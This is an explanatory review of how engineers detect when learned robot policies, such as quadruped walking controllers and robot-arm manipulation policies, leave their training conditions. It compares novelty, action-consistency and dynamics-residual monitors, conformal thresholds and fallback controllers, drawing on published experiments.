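# Detecting when a learned robot policy has left its training conditions, and the controllers that take over

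## What it means for a robot to leave its training conditions

A learned policy is a neural network that turns a robot's observations, such as joint angles or camera images, into motor targets many times a second. The network learns its rules in training, and the range of conditions, states and dynamics that the training covered is its training envelope. Learned policies now walk robots over rubble and fold towels, but a robot outdoors or in someone's home will eventually encounter a floor, an object or a worn part that its training left out. Engineers therefore add a monitor, which raises an alarm when some score passes a threshold as the robot runs, and a fallback controller, which takes over after the alarm. How reliably this arrangement catches unanticipated failures is an open question, and part of the difficulty is in how the terms are defined.

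### How a policy gets its envelope

Legged robots usually learn to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The network tries actions, receives reward for moving forward smoothly, and adjusts over a very large number of attempts in which falls do no damage. But the simulated robot differs from the real one, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators reproduce contact and soft surfaces poorly. Engineers therefore use domain randomization, varying the simulator's physical parameters at random within set ranges in the hope that real conditions will fall inside them.

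In the well-known *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for Unitree's A1, a 12 kg quadruped, on 1.2 billion simulated steps. They varied the friction coefficient, which measures how much sideways force a foot can transmit for a given load before it slips, from 0.05 to 4.5. They also varied the payload from 0 to 6 kg and motor strength from 90% to 110% of nominal. In *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the newer Go2 on narrower ranges of friction (0.40 to 1.25) and added mass (−1 to 2 kg), with the same range of motor strength.

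A quadruped trained on these narrower ranges might be crossing wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.2 when one knee motor overheats and drops to 15% of its normal torque. The tiles are outside this robot's envelope but well inside the one Kumar and colleagues used, while the weakened motor is outside both. The envelope therefore depends on the training run, and the published ranges describe it only partly. For instance, Kumar and colleagues encode friction as a single number for the whole robot, so their table can't represent a floor that is wet under the left feet and dry under the right, even if both friction values are within range.

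Engineers do widen the training ranges, but this can reduce performance. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained with and without motor faults on a simulated Go1. On a healthy robot, a standard network trained with faults had about six times the speed-tracking error of the same network trained only on healthy motors. Kumar and colleagues make the more general point that randomization makes a policy robust but over-conservative. They address this with an adaptation module, a network that estimates hidden properties such as friction and payload from the last half second of motion and passes its estimate to the policy. In simulated tests that went slightly past the training ranges and changed conditions more often than in training, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs,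 against 62.4% for a policy that relied on randomization alone.

Robot arms more often learn from demonstrations, in which people steer the robot through a task and the network learns to reproduce what they did. The envelope is then whatever happened to occur in the recordings, and nobody writes it down. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, notes that even the most capable policies of this kind remain sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting, and to the phrasing of an instruction. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained an arm to wipe up spills with white and gray towels and then gave it a green one, with which it usually failed. In another of their tasks, the towel started out crumpled, a state that appeared in under about 15% of the training data, and it is hard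 to say whether that is inside the envelope. A policy that copies demonstrations can also leave its envelope when nothing in the room has changed. A small error puts the arm in a pose that appears in no demonstration, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors compound.

### Novelty and failure

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model trained on. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that an OOD input does not necessarily mean the model will fail, because the inputs that come from the training distribution and the inputs the model gets right are overlapping but different sets. When they brightened an image classifier's test images in steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. None of these drops marks a natural boundary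 between familiar and unfamiliar images. At the first level of brightening, a monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases.

| Conditions | Outcome of the run | Response of a perfect novelty monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | No alarm | Correct |
| Familiar | Failure | No alarm | Missed failure |
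| Novel | Success | Alarm | False alarm |
| Novel | Failure | Alarm | Correct |

All four combinations occur in robots, and both success in novel conditions and failure in familiar ones are common. Many of the *RMA* results are successes in novel conditions: the A1 carried 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in its training, with a high success rate, and crossed sand and mud without a fall although its simulator contained no sinking ground. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) reports that two learned controllers for a simulated biped stayed stable at a friction coefficient of 0.2, below their training range, so the quadruped need not fall on the wet tiles either. Xu and colleagues report failures in familiar conditions in a simulated task where an arm has to place a square on a peg. Some runs fail with nothing unusual in the scene, because the square slips out of the gripper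 or lands tilted.

A monitor that equates novelty with failure therefore stops some robots that would have coped and misses failures on familiar tasks. The Go1 experiments allow a rough estimate of the first error. With two of the robot's twelve motors limited to between zero and half of their normal torque, the standard network, trained only on healthy motors, stayed upright in 69% of episodes. Every episode was novel, so a monitor that predicted a fall whenever it detected novelty would have been wrong in roughly seven cases out of ten.

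That estimate depends on what counts as failure. You and colleagues count an episode as survived if the robot does not fall, but its speed error with damaged motors was about four times its error with healthy ones. In tests on real arms by Xu and colleagues, most monitors whose thresholds were set only on familiar runs flagged most runs in the new conditions, including successful ones. Those successes were often slow and jerky, however, and the researchers suggest that some may have deserved to count as failures. The duration of a departure from the training data matters as well as its size. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) observes that recent policies trained on demonstrations can often tolerate brief, mild departures but still fail under large ones.

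Novelty can still be a useful signal. While the robot runs, nobody can check whether the policy's next action is right, but a program can compute how far an observation lies from the training data. Guérin and colleagues accept that methods for finding unfamiliar inputs and methods for finding errors are built in the same way, but they object to how these methods are evaluated. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the criterion they propose, that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

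Engineers who certify aircraft software need a further boundary, the operating conditions that the designers specified. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of runway detection from a landing aircraft, distinguishes inputs outside those conditions, inputs inside them but unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model performs badly. If the designers specified wet floors for the quadruped but trained it on dry ones, the wet tiles would pass a check against the specification but fail one against the training data.

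### Foreseen and unforeseen faults

The weak knee motor is outside the envelope, but motor weakening is a familiar fault that a simulator can represent with one number. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) pick a random moment and a random joint in each training episode and scale down that joint's torque from then on. They make the fault more severe as the policy copes, up to complete loss of torque. This kind of training brings the fault only partly inside the envelope. In the Go1 experiments, it raised the standard network's survival from 69% to 88% on pairs of motors that had not failed together in training. *FT-WBC* (2026), a paper on walking robots that carry an arm, accurately describes such work as covering "predefined fault settings".

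A wholly unanticipated fault is one that nobody wrote a parameter for, such as a strip of packing tape that winds round the quadruped's ankle and sticks to the floor at every third step. The policy may still cope, because some of the tape's effects on the leg resemble those of a weaker motor or a heavier load, and varying the listed parameters can prepare a policy for effects outside the list. The A1's success in tall vegetation, which its simulator lacked, suggests this. But the experimenters chose the vegetation and walked the robot into it. Someone has to think of a fault to include it in a planned test, so results on untrained faults are only indirect evidence about unanticipated ones.

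### Alarms and how to score them

A monitor computes a score *s*(*t*) at each moment *t* and raises an alarm the first time *s*(*t*) exceeds a threshold *η*(*t*). The threshold may stay constant or change during the task. Engineers usually set it from the scores of past runs. One method for doing this, conformal prediction, bounds the rate of false alarms if new runs resemble the old ones.

Most measures of quality count whole rollouts, a rollout being one run of the policy from start to success, failure or time limit. The detection rate is the share of failing runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it did. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the correct-silence rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate:

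balanced accuracy = ½ × [detection rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, has a balanced accuracy of 50%. With the best score picked for each setting, Xu and colleagues averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms. Monitors with the same balanced accuracy can behave very differently. One that catches 95% of failures and interrupts 45% of good runs has a balanced accuracy of 75%, as does one that catches 55% of failures and interrupts 5% of good runs.

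AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing scores in the laboratory, but a working robot needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that anyone can find a good one before deployment.

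Neither measure accounts for when the alarm is raised. Agia counts an alarm at any moment of a failing run as a detection, even one raised after the cup has hit the floor. Researchers report timing separately, and in different ways. Xu and colleagues average the time from the start of the run to the alarm. They found that in nearly all simulated settings, one competing monitor raised its alarms after a successful run would have finished. A fallback depends on the lead time between the alarm and the failure it warns of.

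### From alarm to rescue

For the quadruped on the tiles, a good detection rate is worth nothing by itself. The monitor has to raise an alarm, the alarm has to come while something can still be done, control has to pass cleanly from the policy to the fallback, and the fallback has to keep the robot up. The chance of a rescue is the product of these links:

P(rescue) = P(alarm) × P(in time, given an alarm) × P(clean handover, given an alarm in time) × P(fallback works, given all of these)

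If a monitor catches 90% of the runs that would end in a fall, 80% of those alarms come in time, the handover never fails, and the fallback then succeeds in 70% of cases, the system rescues only about half of the failing runs (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), although each figure would look respectable in a paper. If the handover fails one time in twenty, the share drops to 48%. To rescue 90% of failing runs, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

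The formula requires the fallback's success rate from the states in which alarms actually occur, for example with the body already tilting, one foot sliding and a knee that barely pushes. If a team tests its fallback from a standing start on dry ground, even a 95% success rate is not a substitute. Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that difficulty at one stage does not affect the next, but the fault that disrupted the policy may well hamper the fallback too.

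In the Go1 figures, about 31 of every 100 episodes with damaged motors ended in a fall. If detection and takeover together succeeded half the time, they would prevent about 15 or 16 of those falls. But a false alarm in any of the other 69 episodes would switch a robot that would have stayed up to a controller that might let it fall.

### Competence as a property of the whole system

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should ask whether the whole robot, with its sensors, planner, monitors and fallbacks, remains competent on unfamiliar data, rather than how a model's accuracy falls, as machine-learning researchers usually do. To this end, they distinguish distribution shift, a change in the conditions, from a model's domain of competence, the region where one can trust its individual predictions. A model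 may predict badly on a rare input even when conditions have not shifted, because its finite training set hardly covered that input.

Sinha and colleagues' main example is a delivery drone whose vision network may miss a distant bird of an unknown breed or a nearby tree. Missing the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. A monitor that only estimates the network's uncertainty cannot properly rank the two errors by risk, because the risk depends on distance, speed and what the planner does next. It also depends on repetition, since a run of missed detections may be fatal even when a single one would be harmless. The drone also needs a safe response to an alarm. Landing may be dangerous, because a drone with degraded vision could come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to design the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback together. They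 add that a robot can sometimes prevent the problem, for example by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

The paper argues a position from imagined examples and contains no experiments. Its argument is easier to apply to a drone built from separate modules than to a quadruped whose single network runs from sensors to joint targets, but there is evidence for its central claim in quadrupeds too. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation module and left the walking network unchanged, success in simulation fell from 73.5% to 52.1%, so the network's competence depended on the module. The argument's proponents acknowledge that nobody can list everything in the surroundings that affects a learned component, so such a system cannot be proved safe without restrictive assumptions.

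Researchers disagree about which part of the system deserves the most effort. Some would have a monitor learn what successful runs look like and treat departures as warnings, because nobody can collect examples of unforeseen failures. Others would compare the motion a model predicted with the motion the sensors measured, since problems as different as a slippery floor and a weak motor both produce a mismatch. Those who train detectors on recorded failures reply that only failures reveal which departures matter. Control theorists tend to ignore novelty and instead block any action that would take the robot out of the recoverable set, the states from which some available controller can still avoid failure. A fifth group would focus on what the robot does after the alarm. They argue that it needs skills to return to a state from which it can carry on, because a walking robot that merely stops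 in mid-stride may fall.

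## The case for detecting unfamiliar situations without failure examples

Proponents of training a monitor only on successful runs argue first that a robot can fail in many ways. Xu and colleagues show a single trained policy failing in six different ways at placing a square nut on a peg, from never picking the nut up to setting it down at one of three wrong tilts. A household robot with hundreds of tasks would fail in more ways than anyone could list, and a classifier trained on recorded failures may not recognize the others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* adds that provoking failures endangers the robot and its surroundings. Successful runs are already available, because people steer the robot to success when they record demonstrations.

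The limited variety of failure examples is a stronger reason to do without them than the effort of collecting them. Xu and colleagues cite a project in which a robot that reset its own scene gathered about 2,000 runs in roughly two hours, and most laboratories could do that for one task. But such a robot only collects failures that occur in its own laboratory, which won't include those caused by a green towel or a worn motor unless someone introduces one. A detector can instead learn what success looks like and treat departures from it as warnings.

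Most of this research concerns robot arms whose policies generate actions by diffusion or flow matching. Such a policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action chunk, a short plan of future movements. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, takes new camera images and plans again. Since the noise differs each time, the same image can lead to different plans.

### Scores computed from observations

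Ensembles were long the default way to measure unfamiliarity. An engineer trains several copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The data force the copies to agree on inputs like those in training, and nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Five copies might place the gripper within a few millimetres of one another in a familiar scene and 18 cm apart in a strange one. The score is the variance of their outputs:

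*s*(*O*) = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*f*ₘ(*O*) − *f̄*(*O*)‖²

Here *O* is the observation, *M* the number of copies, *f*ₘ(*O*) the output of copy *m* and *f̄*(*O*) the average output. The copies don't have to disagree on an unfamiliar input either, so they can all be wrong in the same way. The robot also has to run every copy at every step. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their experiments because of this extra computation and because earlier work had found that random network distillation did better.

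Random network distillation (RND) needs only two networks. The first, the target *g*, gets random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary numbers. The second, the predictor *f*, learns to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. The score is the copying error:

*s*(*O*) = ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖

The predictor copies the target well only near its training data, because the target's outputs follow no rule that the predictor could learn from a few examples. Researchers first used the method to reward exploring agents for reaching new places. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, applies it to the output of the policy's own image encoder, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers. A small set of runs is then enough to train the predictor, and the score responds to changes that feed into the policy's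 decision, but not to anything the encoder discards.

Xu and colleagues propose a density score, logpZO, which estimates how probable an observation is. Training pairs each observation *O* from a successful run with a sample *Z* of Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and draws a straight line between them:

*O*[*s*] = *O* + *s*(*Z* − *O*), for *s* from 0 to 1

A network *f* learns to predict the direction *Z* − *O* from a point on the line and the value of *s*. When the robot runs, the monitor takes one full step from the new observation in the predicted direction to estimate the matching noise, *Z*ₒ = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0). The density of Gaussian noise falls off as exp(−½‖*Z*‖²), so a long *Z*ₒ indicates an improbable observation, and the score is its squared length, ‖*Z*ₒ‖². Xu and colleagues also tried computing the probability of the observation itself, which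 requires a quantity that is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Their observations contained between 274 and 6,732 numbers.

The single step makes logpZO simpler than its name suggests. At *s* = 0 the network receives the observation without any noise. If training draws the noise independently of the observations, the network's best prediction is the average direction, −*O*, and adding it to *O* gives an estimate near zero for a familiar observation. On an unfamiliar observation the network may fail to cancel *O*, and the remainder is the score. So logpZO, like RND, measures a network's error on a task it learned only from familiar data.

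Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid training an extra network. They monitor vision-language-action models, large policies that take a written instruction along with the camera images. Just before its output layer, such a model computes a list of features *x* for each future action. One pass through the training data gives the features' mean *μ* and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

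*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

This measures distance relative to the spread of the training data. If the features vary independently, one that lies 1 unit from its mean adds 100 to the score when its standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.01 when its standard deviation is 10. The monitor computes the distance for each action in the chunk and keeps the largest. The features also depend on the model's starting noise, so the monitor uses the same noise sample every time to ensure that only the observation can change the score. On the same features, neither RND nor logpZO did better on average by the researchers' combined measure of precision and earliness.

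### Scores computed from planned actions

An unfamiliar observation may be harmless, and what happens next depends on the robot's actions. Other scores therefore measure uncertainty or inconsistency in the policy's plans.

The obvious measure of uncertainty, the variance of the plans, is misleading. Suppose a policy produces 16 plans for passing an obstacle, and consider where each puts the gripper at one moment. If eight put it 10 cm to the left of the obstacle and eight 10 cm to the right, every plan is sound, yet the variance is 100 cm². If the 16 positions spread evenly from left to right, several plans hit the obstacle, and the variance drops to about 38 cm². FIPER uses entropy instead. It divides space into cells, counts the share *p* of the plans that fall into each, and computes:

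*E* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With cells 1 cm wide, the eight-and-eight case fills two cells and has an entropy of 1 bit. The even spread puts each plan in its own cell and has an entropy of 4 bits. FIPER's action-chunk entropy sums the entropies of all the moments in the chunk. Calculating entropy separately for each moment keeps the number of cells manageable, since a grid over whole plans would need far more samples than a robot can draw while it moves.

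A detector can also compare successive plans. If a chunk covers 16 steps and the robot executes 8 before replanning, the last 8 steps of the old chunk overlap with the first 8 of the new one. Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), has a component called STAC that uses this overlap to measure temporal action consistency. At each replanning step, STAC draws a batch of chunks (256 in the version that Xu and colleagues reproduced) and computes a statistical distance between the old and new batches over the shared steps. It adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed threshold.

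Sentinel's second part is meant to detect when a policy consistently does the wrong thing. It gives video of the run to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and asks whether the task is making progress. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* objects that such models are slow and raise an alarm only after an error has become visible. Xu and colleagues left this part out of their comparison to stay close to real time, so their results cover only Sentinel's first part, STAC. The comparisons in the FIPER and *VLA-FAIL* papers also cover only STAC.

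STAC can flag a choice between two good plans as inconsistency. Before the obstacle, half of the sampled plans pass on the left and half on the right. Once the robot has started left, all the new plans pass on the left, so the two batches differ sharply although nothing has gone wrong. The running total is a separate problem because failing runs usually last longer than successful ones, and their totals keep growing after a successful run would have ended. FIPER tested running totals and found that they detected failures mainly by the length of the run, which a timer could also do.

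Seligmann and colleagues compare single plans instead of batches. They measure how far the new chunk departs from the unexecuted part of the old one, then divide by the distance the gripper covers in the new plan, since a mismatch of 1 cm matters more in slow, precise work than in a fast sweep. They smooth the result by making each new value 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.1 times the current mismatch. A single change of plan therefore has little effect, while a constant disagreement reaches 65% of its full value after ten replanning steps. The score takes little extra computation because the policy has already produced both plans. Running it alongside the Mahalanobis distance raised the time per chunk from 136 to 139 milliseconds on one model and from 77 to 78 on another. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC needed 1.45 seconds per step and logpZO at most 0.04 seconds.

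### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural scale, so the threshold has to come from past runs. Suppose an engineer records the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of them. If a twentieth run succeeds under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest score, ignoring ties. The new run therefore has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

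This is conformal prediction in its simplest form. In general, for *M* successful runs and a target false-alarm rate *δ*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the *M* highest scores, where

*k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a target of 5%, *k* is 19. With 99 runs, *k* is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-largest score and a few outliers no longer determine it. With 10 runs, *k* is 11, and there is no eleventh score to use. Ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. The two real-robot tasks in the FIPER experiments had exactly ten runs each.

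The derivation is attractive because it assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution. But the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have collected. If all 19 happen to be smooth, the threshold will be too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. The bound also holds only while new runs resemble the old ones, but a monitor for unfamiliar conditions has to work when new runs differ.

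The bound also does not limit missed failures, because it is calculated without failing runs. A monitor that flagged 5% of runs at random would meet the 5% target and catch 5% of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges that a bound on missed failures would require failure data. Any evidence that these monitors detect failures must therefore come from experiments.

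The threshold can be constant or change during the task. Scores are often lowest at the start and rise in difficult phases, so a constant threshold has to be higher than the scores in the most difficult phase and misses anomalies in the easy ones. Xu and colleagues instead use a band that changes over the course of the task. They split the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives an average score for each moment, and each run in the second gives one number, its largest departure from that average. Applying the conformal rule to these departures gives the width of the band. Since each run again contributes a single number, the bound covers the whole run.

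A cruder method sets a separate alarm threshold at each moment, using the 95th percentile of the scores at that moment. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring moments have similar scores, so the real figure is lower, but the chance of a false alarm during the run can still exceed 5%.

### Tests of single scores

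Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a monitor that combines one score at a time with a threshold. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks. They compared only eight on a real two-armed robot, which had to fold a towel in one task and wipe up a spill in the other, because STAC was too slow to run there. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through some runs, as if someone had bumped it. They judged each score on up to 2,000 runs per simulated setting, but on no more than 50 per setting on the real robot.

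Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms, but these averages use the best score for each setting, picked after the results were in. An engineer has to choose a score beforehand and should expect lower accuracy. Across eight simulated settings and two measures of accuracy, logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, RND in 10 and STAC in 9. A simpler method, which measures the distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations, was in the top three in 3. On the real robot, this clustering method did nearly as well as RND.

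Thresholds set on undisturbed runs still worked after the camera bump in simulation, but on the real robot they caused the many false alarms mentioned earlier, and some monitors' correct-silence rate dropped to nearly zero. The policy folded the crumpled towel in 29 of 50 runs, so a monitor that flagged every run would have interrupted all 29 successes. Xu and colleagues got better results when they set the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions, but that requires knowing about the crumpled towel and recording successes with it, which isn't possible for a condition nobody expected.

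When FAIL-Detect succeeded, its alarms were often easy to interpret. Its score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, when two arms fumbled a hammer between them, and when a fold failed. These alarms detect an accident that is already under way, which is more useful when the robot can pick the nut up again than when it has dropped a glass. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score could miss a purely visual change.

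### Requiring one signal or both

FIPER combines RND with action-chunk entropy. It sums each score over a sliding window of recent moments, because policies often succeed despite one odd observation but not despite a series of them. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same moment. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* evaluates FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). It also tests an "or" rule, under which either signal is enough to raise an alarm. The alarm times below are fractions of the maximum run length.

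| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | Successful runs left alone | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both signals | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Both signals | Separate for each moment | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Either signal | Band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either signal | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
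| Either signal | Separate for each moment | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

In its headline result, FIPER caught 92% of failures and interrupted 35% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78. This result uses a threshold computed separately for each moment, which FIPER's false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The guarantee does cover the band, which gives the same balanced accuracy but catches only 72% of failures and raises alarms later. The developers chose the window length and threshold type based on results from these same five tasks, so FIPER might perform worse on other tasks.

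Even the band interrupted 16% of successful runs, above its targets of 1% to 10%. Some of those runs took place in changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The developers also used the same runs to train the RND predictor and to set the threshold. They concede that the proof requires separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well. Ten runs per real task were also too few to guarantee most of the targets.

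Requiring both a high RND score and high entropy reduces false alarms because the two signals give them for different reasons. A new towel raises the RND score even if the policy handles it easily and its plans are all similar. A familiar scene can raise the entropy if the people who recorded the demonstrations did the task in different ways. Both signals are rarely high at the same time in a successful run, but they often are in a failing one, since a policy that receives unfamiliar inputs tends to produce scattered plans.

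The table allows a rough check of this explanation. A run that triggers both signals at once counts under both rules, so the two rules' rates can't add up to more than the rates of the two signals used alone. With the band, the rules' rates add up to 98% for successful runs (82% and 16%) and 170% for failing ones (98% and 72%). If both rules used the same windows, a single signal would on average have interrupted at least 49% of successful runs and caught at least 85% of failing ones. Compared with that average, requiring both signals lowers detection by at least 13 percentage points and false alarms by at least 33.

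When the developers tuned each method separately, the margin was smaller. RND alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, entropy alone had 0.74 and the pair had 0.78. The pair did no better than entropy alone at stacking blocks or pushing the T. Most of the average gain came from the chair task, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96.

Seligmann and colleagues instead raise an alarm when either the Mahalanobis distance or the inconsistency between plans exceeds a constant threshold, on the grounds that the two scores catch different failures. Plans became inconsistent when the arm moved in rapid jerks. The Mahalanobis distance did better when the policy endlessly repeated a failed grasp or fell back on default movements unrelated to the scene. In such runs the plans may agree perfectly, so a rule that required both signals would miss the failure.

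They tested two models, the large π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each, and on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds disturbances to standard tasks. Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the detection rate. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random monitor's score equals the share of runs that fail, so these scores can't be compared with balanced accuracy. On the real tasks, the combined monitor scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5.

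Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of plan inconsistency and Mahalanobis distance is reliable across tasks, but their results only partly support this. Across the twelve pairings of a real task with a model, the combination beat plan inconsistency alone in four, tied in three and lost in five. In the kitchen task with π0.5, adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.74. The combination's clearest benefit was earlier detection with X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus. The scores don't depend on a threshold, so they can't show how many good runs the monitor would interrupt at a given threshold.

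If failure could hurt someone, FIPER also recommends letting either signal trigger the alarm and using the constant threshold. This combination caught 93% of failures and interrupted 57% of successful runs.

Neither rule helps when both the features and the plans look normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops with full confidence before finishing the task, and one that competently does something other than its instruction. If a robot told to put away the red cup smoothly puts away the blue one, its plans agree with one another, and the camera images may closely match the training data. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel did.

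### Choosing a score without failures

Although these methods need no failures for training, their developers used failures to decide which method works. This matters because the rankings change with the policy and the task. In the simulated tests by Seligmann and colleagues, STAC was the best of six monitors with X-VLA, with an average area of 1.00, and the worst with π0.5, at 0.45. On the six real tasks with X-VLA, it came last in five and first in one.

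How well a monitor works depends partly on how the policy fails. A consistency score suits a policy that jerks when it fails, while a score based on observations suits one that freezes. Nobody can tell from successful runs alone how a new policy will fail, so a team has to record some failures to pick the right score, even if it never trains on them. The choice may still be wrong for kinds of failure missing from those recordings.

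## The case for watching the robot's dynamics

Some engineers would avoid this choice for walking robots by monitoring the robot's motion instead of its camera images or plans. They argue that a physical fault matters to a controller only if it makes the body move differently from what the commands should produce. On wet tiles a foot slides too far, a weak knee motor lets the leg sag, and tape round an ankle jerks the leg back. Each time, a model that predicts healthy motion will be wrong, and that error reveals the problem even if nobody foresaw its cause.

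Control engineers have compared machines' measured behaviour with the predictions of mathematical models since at least the 1970s, a practice that predates learned policies. They call the difference a residual. The models traditionally came from the equations of physics, but newer monitors learn a model from recordings of the robot working normally.

### How a residual becomes an alarm

At each moment *t*, a dynamics model *f* takes the robot's state *s*(*t*), such as its joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt, together with the action *a*(*t*), and predicts the next state. The monitor subtracts this prediction from what the sensors then measure:

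*e*(*t*) = *s*(*t*+1) − *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

These errors come in different units. A joint angle might normally be off by 0.01 radians and a joint speed by 0.5 radians per second. The monitor therefore divides each error by its usual size on healthy runs, σᵢ, and combines the *n* scaled errors into one number:

*r*(*t*) = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*e*ᵢ(*t*)/σᵢ)²]

On a healthy robot, *r* stays around 1. A hard foot strike may push it up for a moment although nothing is wrong, while a worn motor may raise it only a little but at every step. To tell them apart, the monitor accumulates the excess in a cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954:

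*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t*−1) + *r*(*t*) − 1 − *k*)

The 1 is the normal residual, and *k* is the slack allowed for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when *C* reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. As long as the residual is about 1, the sum keeps falling back to zero. If a fault raises the residual to 2, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches the threshold after about 10 steps, which is 0.2 seconds at 50 steps per second. One foot strike with a residual of 4 adds only 2.5, which drains away in five steps once the residual returns to about 1. But the sum never builds up if a fault raises the residual to a steady 1.4, because the increase is within the slack. A smaller slack or a lower threshold would catch weaker faults sooner but cause more false alarms.

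The usual error σᵢ should come from healthy runs, even if the model outputs an uncertainty with each prediction. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues trained such a model for a quadruped in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) and then applied a disturbance the model had never encountered. Its prediction error and its predicted uncertainty rose together. If an error grows from 2 cm to 6 cm and the monitor divides it by an uncertainty that has also tripled, the scaled residual doesn't change and the monitor raises no alarm.

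### A thousand predictions at each step

Healthy motion also varies, so a single prediction can be wrong without any fault. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, therefore use an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the same recordings. Each network outputs a bell curve for every number in the next state. The monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network and scores the step by the closest of the 1,000:

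score(*t*) = min over *b*, *j* of (1/*n*) Σ (*ŝ*ᵢ(*b*, *j*) − *s*ᵢ(*t*+1))²

Here *ŝ*(*b*, *j*) is sample *j* from network *b*. Taking the minimum means a step counts as normal if even one prediction is good. With very many samples, one would land near almost any outcome by luck, but Haider and colleagues did not encounter this problem with 200 per network.

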